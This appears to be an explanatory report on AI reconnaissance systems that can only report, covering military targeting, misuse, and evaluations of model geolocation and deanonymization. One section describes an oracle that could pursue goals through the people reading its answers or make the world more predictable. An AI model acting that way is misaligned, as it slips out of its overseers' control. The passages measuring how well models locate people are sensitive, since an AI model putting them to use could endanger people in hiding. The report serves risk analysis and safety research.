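# AI reconnaissance that can only report: informing, targeting and the risk of misuse

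## What is a system that can only report, and how does a report lead to an attack?

Armies, police forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence to find people and things. The software spots vehicles in drone video, identifies faces, works out where a photograph was taken, or ranks addresses by how likely each is to contain hidden weapons. Much of this software can only report what it finds, by drawing a box on a screen or adding an entry to a file. Whoever reads the report decides what happens next.

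A *report-only system* is an AI system that gathers or analyses information and passes its findings to people, but cannot act on them itself. It cannot fire a weapon, arrest anyone or break into a computer. This limit can be a safeguard, because a person has to act before anyone gets hurt. How much it protects people depends on how much work is still needed to turn the finding into harm, and on what that person wants.

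A system that can only report is usually contrasted with an *autonomous weapon system*. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), define this as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but it can work without them. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the Pentagon's directive on these weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials and world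 leaders often cite such a "human in the loop" rule.

The legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska offered a more practical test at a 2023 panel, which Woodcock wrote up in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. Klonowska asked whether the software can connect its data processing to the use of force. If it can, it is classed with weapons, whether or not a person also has a role. If a person has to turn the output into action, it is decision support.

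### Describing, predicting, recommending

Most report-only systems in military targeting are *decision support systems*, software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun stress that these functions are not cumulative, so one program may do all three and another only one. The functions differ a good deal in how much they leave to the person.

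Software that only describes what it sees still filters and flags. It marks the trucks in an hour of video and drops the empty road. The analyst still has to work out what a truck is doing there and whether it matters, but no longer chooses what to look at. This matters because nobody goes back over the rest. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on field research and talks with more than fifty military practitioners, put the share of drone video that American analysts could process at 10 to 15 percent. Labels matter too, because marking a truck "hostile" instead of "vehicle" settles whether it is a threat before the analyst has considered the question.

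With a prediction, an analyst also loses the chance to check by looking. The analyst can look at a picture to see whether it shows a truck, but can't see where the truck will be in an hour or whether enemy troops will move tonight. The forecast has to be judged by its source or by its fit with other intelligence.

A recommendation leaves the person the least to decide. The software nominates a target or proposes a course of action, and the person may only have to say yes or no. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales, told the same panel that when software detects objects in satellite images, people further down the line can still catch its errors. When it selects actions, there is "significantly less human buffer", in Woodcock's summary. The design of the screen makes some difference. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how soldiers work with machines, contrasted a system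 that shows only its highest-scoring option with one that sets out the pros and cons of several, which lets the user be more critical. Whether users are then more critical depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports or fails to report.

None of these outputs is a legal judgement. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave the panel the example of software that detects the shape of a tank. The software does not assess the context, including the presence of civilians, that determines whether attacking the tank at that moment is lawful. Even if the detection is perfect, someone still has to make that judgement.

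### The kill chain, step by step

According to the think tank CNAS (2021), soldiers call the sequence of actions that ends in an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence or *kill chain*. The standard version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In an invented example, a drone is circling over a road outside a contested town.

The drone's camera films the road. Software draws a box around a shape and classifies it as a military truck, with a confidence score of, say, 87 percent. This is the *find* step, which produces only the label and the score.

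To *fix* the truck means to work out where it is. The software uses the drone's position, the camera's angle and a map of the terrain to convert the box on the screen into a pair of coordinates. To *track* the truck, the software links the detections from one frame to the next and updates the coordinates as the truck moves. The output is still only information, but a weapon can use it directly.

People do most of their work in the *target* step. An analyst proposes the truck as a possible target, which is called *target nomination*. Military doctrine places several checks around nomination, which Ekelhof describes from NATO's procedures. Vetting means checking whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target serves the enemy in the way its file describes. Validation means checking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement,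 and considering what would happen if the target were left alone. Staff match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The commander then approves the target, rejects it or suspends it for lack of intelligence. The groundwork can take months in a planned campaign, but there is far less time when the target is a truck that may drive off.

Every step before the commander's approval produces only information: a label, coordinates, a track or a nomination. The approval is a decision, and only the *engage* step, when a crew fires the weapon, applies force. In the *assess* step, the drone takes new pictures and software compares them with those from before the attack. This produces more information, which may start the next round.

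Someone counting the steps in an attack could conclude that an unarmed system can do nearly all of them. Practitioners have said something similar about human work. Ekelhof reports an estimate, without vouching for it, that targeting is 85 to 90 percent an intelligence task. Ekelhof also complains that the debate on autonomous weapons overlooked unarmed software, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven for analysing drone video, because it merely "supports" a human decision. Software that shapes which targets reach the approved list may be as influential as software that releases the weapon, or more so.

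SIPRI's comparison supports the same conclusion. Blanchard and Bruun condense several military doctrines into a four-phase cycle and ask where each kind of system operates in it.

| Phase of the targeting cycle | AI decision support | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Setting overall goals | Mostly an aspiration so far; wargaming software may influence goals indirectly | No role |
| Identifying targets and choosing means | Nominates and ranks targets, helps plan attacks and choose munitions, estimates harm to civilians | No role |
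| Carrying out the mission | Tracks chosen targets, alerts operators to their location, indicates which weapon is available | Identifies, selects and attacks |
| Assessing the result | Helps assess damage and write after-action reports | No role |

An autonomous weapon has a narrower job than a decision support system. It carries out a general decision that people made beforehand, such as "attack radars of this type in this area", and selects the particular target itself. A decision support system is used throughout the cycle but leaves the particular decision to a person. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

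### One machine, two settings

A single machine can combine both kinds of system. The American Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar that detects aircraft and missiles, a computer that classifies them and launchers that shoot them down. Blanchard and Bruun call its two firing modes manual and "auto-fire", while Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls them semi-automatic and automatic. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, worked on the system on and off for more than 35 years.

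A Patriot battery's radar and operators' screens do the same work in semi-automatic and automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it, but one switch puts it in automatic mode, where it fires unless a person halts it. The battery is never strictly a report-only system, because it includes launchers, but in semi-automatic mode its software works like one, since a person has to act on what it reports before anything is fired.

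People can also lose track of which mode a system is in. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot had destroyed a British aircraft, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so they had crews put the launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode. This let it classify a threat but not fire at it. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were, the first available launcher fired once it was ready, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

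The earlier loss, of a Royal Air Force Tornado and its crew of two, looks more like a failure of decision support. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the battery crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The system requested an identification signal and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The summary also blames "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters. It is harder to say how far the decision to launch was the crew's own. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that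 advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the operating protocol in that war as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software.

Both aircraft were *false positives*, meaning they were reported as targets when they were not. Even a very accurate system produces many false positives when real targets are rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts eleven engagements by American units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is roughly one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but 18 percent of engagements. If one sortie in a thousand had set off a false report, there would have been 41 false reports and nine true ones, and a crew that believed every report would have been wrong about four times out of five. The same arithmetic applies to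 any software that looks for a few fighters in a city of civilians.

### Error, carelessness and misuse

The truck outside the town might have been carrying flour, but it could still end up destroyed in three quite different ways.

It could be an *honest error*: the software misreads the shape, and the analyst and the commander make the checks that could fairly be expected of them but still miss the mistake. Or it could be *careless use*: the analyst skips the vetting, or the unit runs software built for open desert in a crowded suburb, where it is prone to fail. The same event can be an honest error by some people and careless use by others. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement. But a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified some tracks, and Hawley found that this knowledge was never included in operator training,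 so the crew's honest error was also, at least in part, the result of carelessness by people above them.

The remaining possibility is *misuse*, the deliberate use of a system to do wrongful harm. The software has made no mistake, and the officer knows that the truck carries flour but wants it hit anyway, perhaps to starve the town. (Hawley takes the phrase "automation misuse" from the researchers Parasuraman and Riley, but it means over-reliance on a machine, which belongs under carelessness.) Some cases are hard to classify. Davison noted at the 2023 panel that being a man of a certain age with a weapon in a certain area is not a lawful basis for attack, and that software which learns to select such men has an unlawful practice built into it. The software may still be highly accurate at selecting them. Using it is misuse if commanders know that the practice is unlawful, and carelessness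 if they never asked.

The system's inability to attack is less of a safeguard against deliberate misuse than against error or carelessness. Blanchard and Bruun, who limit their comparison to unintended harm, point out that a person must first believe the output and then act on it. In cases of error or carelessness, that person may notice that something is wrong. The officer who wants the flour truck destroyed has no such mistake to notice, and will take the action that the software cannot.

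The output usually doesn't reveal the purpose either, because most of this software is *dual use*, meaning it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Ekelhof describes a program under development at an American intelligence agency for *geolocation*, which here means working out where a photograph was taken. It might locate a missile launcher within minutes from a picture on social media. A rescue team could use such a program to find a lost hiker, and a militia could use it to find a witness in hiding, with a set of coordinates as the output in both cases.

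## Why might a system that cannot act be safer?

Coordinates reported by an AI system cause no harm until somebody uses them. Most arguments for preferring systems that only report are based on this gap between the finding and the harm, but they differ on why the gap helps. Someone may spot a mistake or refuse to go on, or the delay itself may help.

### A false report harms nobody by itself

An autonomous weapon can attack because of a mistake, whereas a mistaken report can lead to an attack only if somebody believes it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore describe the risk from the weapon as direct and the risk from decision support as "in principle, indirect".

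A system that can only report may be safer than an autonomous weapon because people can still examine each case after receiving its report. With an autonomous weapon, they have to exercise most of their control in advance, by limiting the types of target, the area and the length of the mission. After that, they can only watch and be ready to use a kill switch. The advantage doesn't come from accuracy, since both systems may run the same software, fail in the same unfamiliar surroundings and be fooled by the same enemy tricks.

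If software can only report targets, people can reject false ones before an attack. Suppose that the software nominates N targets, that a share f of them is false, and that reviewers catch a share c of the false ones. The number of wrongful attacks is then N × f × (1 − c), compared with N × f for a weapon that acted on its own identifications. With 1,000 nominations, 10 percent of them false, reviewers who catch four out of five false ones cut the wrongful attacks from 100 to 20. But if the software also lets headquarters attack five times as many targets, the number rises back to 100, even if the reviewers stay just as careful.

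The argument holds only if reviewers catch a good share of the errors and don't receive more nominations than they can check. The errors must also be ones a reviewer could notice. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system with inaccurate information about the presence of civilians. If such a system wrongly shows a building as empty, the reviewer has no particular reason to doubt it.

Above all, c counts only false reports, so even perfect reviewing does nothing about a correct report in the wrong hands.

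### A person can refuse

A person can also believe a report, accept that an attack would be lawful, and still decline to fire. The law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, base their case against autonomous weapons on this freedom. They concede, for the sake of argument, that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. But those laws permit force against legitimate targets without requiring it, so a soldier can spare a target that would be hit by a machine that attacks every lawful target it finds.

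One example, cited by the philosopher Michael Walzer, comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he also held his fire partly because the trousers made it hard to see the man as a "Fascist". The man was a lawful target, so stricter compliance with the law would not have protected him.

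An obvious objection is that soldiers also act on anger and cruelty, so the lives they spare out of mercy must be weighed against those they take in rage. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that arguments from compassion have to answer this, but their own argument doesn't depend on how many lives are saved. They regard the ability to do otherwise, for whatever reason, as part of human dignity, and they intend the argument to hold even where human control doesn't reduce harm. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians survive may find that hard to accept, because if machines did comply better, keeping people in control could mean more civilian deaths.

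Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference for human dignity between autonomous weapons and decision support, because with decision support a person still chooses. They also raise the awkward case of a frontline soldier who fires at coordinates from a remote command centre that may itself use AI. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier after seeing him run while holding up his trousers. A soldier with only a grid reference is just as free to refuse, but has much less information for making that decision.

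A related argument concerns accountability. Shany and Shereshevsky summarise it but do not make it part of their own case. Many scholars argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for an attack unless a person was involved in the decision. A guiding principle of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control". If a system can only report, a person has to approve any attack, and a court or a superior can ask that person why. This assumes the person had enough time and information to decide otherwise. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was easy to identify, but some of the fault lay with the people responsible for the crew's training.

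Unlike the argument from indirect harm, the arguments from refusal and accountability have some force against deliberate misuse. A commander who wants a village destroyed needs a crew to do it, and someone in that crew may refuse, report the order or fear a trial. With autonomous weapons, the commander might need far fewer people, or none. But this protection requires a second person who does not share the commander's aims and can withstand what Shany and Shereshevsky call significant organisational pressures, so it does not apply to someone acting alone, such as a stalker using a geolocation program.

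### Mistakes spread more slowly

An autonomous weapon applies the same targeting decision to every object that fits it, so one flaw can quickly cause many mistaken strikes. If twenty armed drones run software that mistakes water tankers for fuel trucks, all twenty could strike within a minute. If the same software can only report, an analyst still receives twenty false nominations, but pictures from the first strike may show water on the road before anyone launches the second.

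Even a short pause before firing can be enough to prevent a mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) describe an example in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. An attack helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be burying a bomb. The crew did not have to shoot immediately, so they moved to look from another angle, saw that the two were children and held fire. The military term for this is *tactical patience*.

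The argument holds only if the people involved have such a pause and use it. Blanchard and Bruun list faster decisions among the purposes of decision support, so people may use the time that software saves to carry out more attacks rather than to think. Some situations leave little time anyway, as when the Patriot crew had about a minute. Delay also does little to stop misuse, since someone planning a murder can think it over for a week and still want to do it.

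### Better information can spare civilians

A reconnaissance report can prevent harm as well as cause it. Lewis and Ilachinski used CNA's analyses of about 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere to work out how armies unintentionally harm civilians.

In about half of the incidents in which the American military harmed civilians in Afghanistan, the "target" itself was civilian. The military had assumed that it was usually hitting genuine targets with civilians nearby. Precision-guided weapons do not prevent these mistakes, because they accurately hit the wrong people. Sometimes soldiers had misread somebody's appearance or behaviour as a threat. In other cases they had correct information about an enemy but attached it to the wrong person or vehicle. Where the target was genuine, the attackers did not expect most of the harm to civilians. People were inside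 a building, or moved into the area at the last moment, when drone operators had often zoomed in on the target.

Lewis and Ilachinski picked out four tasks as promising places to start with AI.

| What went wrong | What software might do |
|---|---|
| Civilians entered the target area just before the strike | Watch the surroundings for new arrivals and alert the crew |
| The estimate of civilian harm was out of date | Compare new images with the old ones and flag changes, such as extra vehicles near a building |
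| The crew began by following the right vehicle and ended up following another | Recognise that it is no longer the same vehicle |
| The crew missed a red cross or red crescent, which can be hard to make out in infrared | Detect the symbol and alert the crew or its commanders |

The Australian military had already run field experiments on detecting protected symbols. The other three were proposals, though they relied on existing techniques. The study therefore has strong evidence about what went wrong, but much less about whether software would have corrected it. In a follow-up, CNA identified twelve pathways to civilian harm and concluded that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them, though this conclusion doesn't establish by how much.

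Lewis and Ilachinski applied their ideas to the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) recounts that the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter, and the strike killed ten civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software could have warned of people entering the area and triggered an automatic pause, and that it could also have built up a picture of ordinary civilian activity. American analysts considered visits to suspected enemy locations when developing a target, but had no equivalent process for signs of innocence, such as the targeted car's reported stop at the aid organisation's premises that day.

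This last idea looks the most promising. The warning about new arrivals is difficult because software can't detect people the camera isn't filming, and according to RAND, the children were outside the frame of the drone's video. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the US Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video also played a role.

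There is better evidence that information helps commanders who are trying to spare civilians. In 2009 analysts led by CNA began studying incidents in Afghanistan while the fighting went on, and the international force changed its rules for air strikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year. The analysts also found that harm had increased overall when the force stopped firing warning shots. It had stopped because a few shots had hurt civilians, but this took away one of the only ways to warn approaching drivers. The findings changed what soldiers did, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes for the fall in harm, and the analysts were people, not software.

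The argument depends on the information being good and its users wanting to spare civilians. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law) warns that weak analysis can distort target identification and estimates of civilian harm, so that soldiers fail to take precautions they could have taken. Lewis and Ilachinski write that they do not see militaries seeking tools because they protect civilians, and that what remains is "a matter of will".

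This is also an argument for good information more than for systems that cannot act, because a detector for red crosses could be built into an autonomous weapon to stop it from firing.

### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

AI theorists reached a similar idea from a different worry, that a very capable system might pursue its own goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a charity that worked on this danger, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it.

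Karnofsky described two programs, a tool and an agent, that both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given data D. The tool then summarises A for a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries out A. Since nothing in the tool's instructions directs it to maximise P in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive the user. It might misunderstand a question and rank a poor option first, but that would be an ordinary error. The argument depends on calculation and execution being separable steps, as Karnofsky thought they were in nearly all modern software.

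An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had explored. Karnofsky objected that discussions of oracles usually pictured an agent shut in a box, whose goals people had to contain or carefully design. A tool would have no such goals. The same distinction applies to report-only systems, because a system that cannot act may still have goals and could pursue them through the people who read its answers.

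*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an oracle that tries to maximise the accuracy of its predictions over the long run. One good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. Even an oracle without this aim can affect what it predicts, as when an election forecast influences the vote.

The proposed alternative, *Scientist AI*, is a design for a system with no goals. The proposal rests on the argument that an AI needs three properties to be dangerous in this way: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence. One part would generate theories that explain a fixed body of data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Training would never reward the system for what happens after someone reads its answer, and the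 system would carry no memory from one question to the next. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system's answer had no effect.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor of this kind. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could produce, and nothing in the training favours them. The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. For instance, the method requires software that separates facts in the training data from mere claims, and the paper specifies what this software must do but does not supply a finished algorithm.

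A report-only system is therefore not automatically a Scientist AI. It lacks the means to act, but whether it has goals depends on how its developers trained it. There is little reason to think a truck detector has goals, but the answer is less clear for a language model that recommends attacks. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, warned in 2025 that even their design might regain some of an agent's dangers if people asked it for plans of action.

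### A user with bad goals

*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would only show both plans to a person, who would hopefully choose the second.

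The safety here comes from the user's values. If a militia leader asked instead how to empty a district of its inhabitants, the tool would return a ranked list of methods with the likely effects of each. The more honest and accurate the tool was, the more useful it would be for this purpose. Karnofsky considered people who might build an agent to gain power, and recommended stopping them with security measures that did not involve the tool's design.

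Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI is intended to prevent accidental loss of control and that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse". They describe someone asking it for help with a biological weapon, a more powerful explosive or propaganda to sway an election. They also describe someone turning it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding the results back in. The 2026 proof by Bengio and colleagues does not cover harm by people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, such as an officer who wants the flour truck destroyed. Nor does it cover mistakes that such a predictor makes because it has too little data or computing power, such as identifying the flour truck as a military one.

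The proposed remedy is a *guardrail*, a check that estimates how likely an answer is to lead to harm and withholds it if the risk is too high. The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. If answering would raise the chance of some disaster from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the odds go up about tenfold, and a strict enough guardrail would block the answer. *AI Safety* (2026) places the same kind of predictor inside systems that do act, where it would, for example, check a software patch before the system installs it.

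A guardrail might well prevent some misuse, but it would do so by making the system refuse to report, which is a different safeguard from being unable to act. It also depends on the system's owner wanting it. An army can't use a guardrail that blocks all harm, because attacks are meant to cause harm, so somebody has to decide which harms are wrongful. If the officer who wants to target the flour truck makes that decision, the guardrail won't protect the truck. Bengio and colleagues stressed in 2025 that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks, and called for laws and international treaties as well.

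The arguments from indirect harm, slower mistakes and better information address error and carelessness, and work best when the people using the system want to avoid harm. Tool AI and Scientist AI address loss of control, in which the system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. Only refusal and accountability offer much protection against misuse, and they work only if the person who intends harm needs help from someone who might refuse, or has reason to fear punishment.

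## How much does information alone help someone who intends harm?

To kill a witness in hiding, a militia has to find out where the witness lives and then get there with a weapon. If an attack needs both, the chance of harm is the chance of finding the target multiplied by the chance of reaching it afterwards:

P(harm) ≈ P(find) × P(reach, once found)

The formula is approximate because some attackers can skip the search. A militia willing to shell the whole district doesn't need an address. For most others, a report-only system raises the chance of finding the target and leaves the chance of reaching it roughly unchanged. The *bottleneck argument* is that how much the system helps therefore depends on whether finding the target or reaching it was holding the attacker back.

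### Relative and absolute gains

Suppose the militia has gunmen and vehicles but nobody who is good at searching. In this invented example, it has a 2 percent chance of finding the witness and an 80 percent chance of reaching the witness once it has an address. A lone sympathiser abroad is just as bad at searching and has no weapon or way into the country. Both then get software that raises their chance of finding the witness to 20 percent.

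| | P(find) | P(reach, once found) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia without the software | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Militia with the software | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Sympathiser without the software | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Sympathiser with the software | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |

The software makes both the militia and the sympathiser ten times as likely to kill the witness. But it adds 14.4 percentage points to the militia's chance and only 0.18 points to the sympathiser's, so the militia's increase is 80 times as large.

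A small relative increase in risk can also be a large absolute one. An intelligence service might already find 60 percent of such witnesses and reach 90 percent of those it finds, which gives each witness a 54 percent chance of being harmed. If the software raises the share it finds to 90 percent, that chance rises to 81 percent. The risk is only one and a half times as high, but the increase of 27 percentage points is larger than the militia's.

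Researchers measure *uplift*, the increase in someone's ability that a tool provides, as either a ratio or a difference. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, mostly use the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as a difference in expected damage. The difference is the better guide to how many people will get hurt, though the ratio is useful for identifying which step a tool has changed.

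The total harm also depends on how many attackers there are. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors by how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If there were five such militias and 2,000 such sympathisers, each looking for one witness, the software would add 0.72 expected killings by the militias and 3.6 by the sympathisers. A tool that anyone can download could therefore do most of its harm through people who are nearly harmless individually. In their nine models of computer attacks, Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by contrast, stresses that a capability does more damage when its adopter is already very capable and wants to cause a lot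 of harm.

Real estimates of this kind are unreliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two figures for the chance that an AI-assisted computer attack succeeds from start to finish. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gives 8.4 percent, while evidence from tests of a complete attack suggests 60 percent. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. One possible reason is that an attacker who fails at one step can often try another route, which multiplying fixed steps does not account for. The formula is useful for working out where a tool matters, but much less useful for predicting how many attacks will follow.

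### When finding the target was never the problem

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American agencies removed maps and aerial images from public view because they feared terrorists would use them. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a RAND study, examined how much such material would help an attacker. It separated the information needed to choose and locate a target from the information needed to plan the attack, such as a building's internal layout and current security.

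Attackers could find information for choosing a target in many places, so hiding one map achieved little. The information they needed to plan an attack was scarce, and public maps rarely supplied it. Of 629 federal datasets chosen as most likely to describe critical sites, fewer than 6 percent looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 percent were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and none was essential.

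An AI system that locates power stations would add almost nothing, because P(find) for a power station is already close to one. P(find) is lower for a person who is hiding, so an AI system could add more there. Baker and colleagues also assessed datasets one by one, whereas finding a person often means combining pieces of information that are useless separately, which used to take a skilled analyst.

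### What AI models can find

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* in September 2026. The paper reports the company's tests and covers the "find" and "fix" steps of the kill chain. Anthropic also tested *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the developer can't cut off a user who misuses them.

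In one test, models had to work out which accounts on different social media platforms belonged to the same person, and which people mattered to an investigation. Anthropic used AI to write the posts for the 200 tasks, which were set in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the evidence was noisier and the account holders had been more careful.

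The median task contained about 37,000 words. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce a complete assessment, while a person would need about two and a half hours just to read the material. The posts were repetitive and sounded unnatural, so Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not a forecast of how the models would do on real people. These flaws affect the speed comparison less, since it depends mainly on the amount of text.

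Another test used 6,000 photographs from the website Flickr. The models had to identify where each was taken without searching the web or reading any location data in the file.

| Model | Median error | Placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

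Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is. The median error was 151 km for the top 0.01 percent of players and 1,714 km for a much lower division. The comparison is rough because players could look around and move through the scene, which helps, and their scenes were always on a street, whereas the photographs were more varied. Anthropic had also removed pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models did about as well on photographs newer than their training data, so they had probably not just memorized the pictures.

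The share of photographs placed within a kilometre would matter more to a gunman than the median error. The best model placed nearly a quarter of them that closely, whereas an estimate that is off by the median of 37 km is no use to him. By this measure the open-weight model, Kimi K3, looks more worrying than its median error suggests. It has almost the same median error as Sonnet 5 but came within a kilometre 1.7 times as often.

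The remaining test used Twitter posts from 2010. Anthropic removed the names, gave the models a week of posts from each of 1,697 users, and asked where each user lived. This time the models could do limited web searches. Median errors ranged from 20 km for Mythos Preview to 31 km for Sonnet 5, with the open-weight models Kimi K3 at 26 km and GLM 5.2 at 31 km. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km.

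At least one model reliably placed 135 of these users, or 8 percent, within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had revealed where they lived by mentioning a street, a dormitory or a named venue. Seventeen had not, but the models located them from clues such as slang, local sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic attributed the other 23 mostly to luck. Some clues also misled the models. In one case, two models searched family records for a surname from a user's memorial post and placed the user about 90 km from home.

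The restrictions on searching may have held the models back, so a less scrupulous user might get better results. On the other hand, none of the tests involved following somebody in near real time or finding a vehicle in open country. Anthropic also says it did not measure uplift directly. That would require comparing people who search with the models to people who search without them. The tests show that P(find) can be high for some targets, but not how much the models raised it.

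### Cost and secrecy

Anthropic argues that the cost of this kind of search has protected people more than secrecy has. Much of the data needed to find somebody is free online, cheap to buy or already in an intelligence service's files, but analysts who could search it and connect the pieces were scarce.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile, removed the link and other direct identifiers, and had an AI agent try to identify each person. The agent named 226 of them (67 percent) correctly and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers say a dedicated human investigator could need hours to do the same.

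These users were probably easier to identify than most, since people who link their accounts openly may not have tried to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the success rate. They still conclude that "practical obscurity", the protection people had because unmasking them was too expensive to do widely, no longer holds.

The fall in price matters most to someone who wants to find many people. A stalker fixated on one person may already have been willing to search every evening, so the time it took never protected that victim very well. But for an agency that wants to name 10,000 anonymous critics, the work would take about 20 analysts a full year at four hours per critic, while AI could do it for $40,000 at $4 per critic. At the error rate in the Hacker News test, the agency would also put the wrong name to about 740 accounts, and some of the people wrongly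 named might be punished for things that others had written.

### People who already had the means

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from the same month, describes people who used Claude for surveillance and weapons work before the company banned them. In China, a single office used an AI assistant to gather intelligence on religious groups, work previously done by many teams of analysts, and produced thousands of investigations a month. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for intercepting communications across all three of the country's mobile networks. Banning the consultant didn't stop the system, which ran on local computers with a different model. Someone linked to Iran used Claude to assemble public information on the positions of American naval forces and develop targeting recommendations.

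Six other cases concerned conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them, and in the other two they used it to buy equipment or gather intelligence on a foreign weapon. The group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed.

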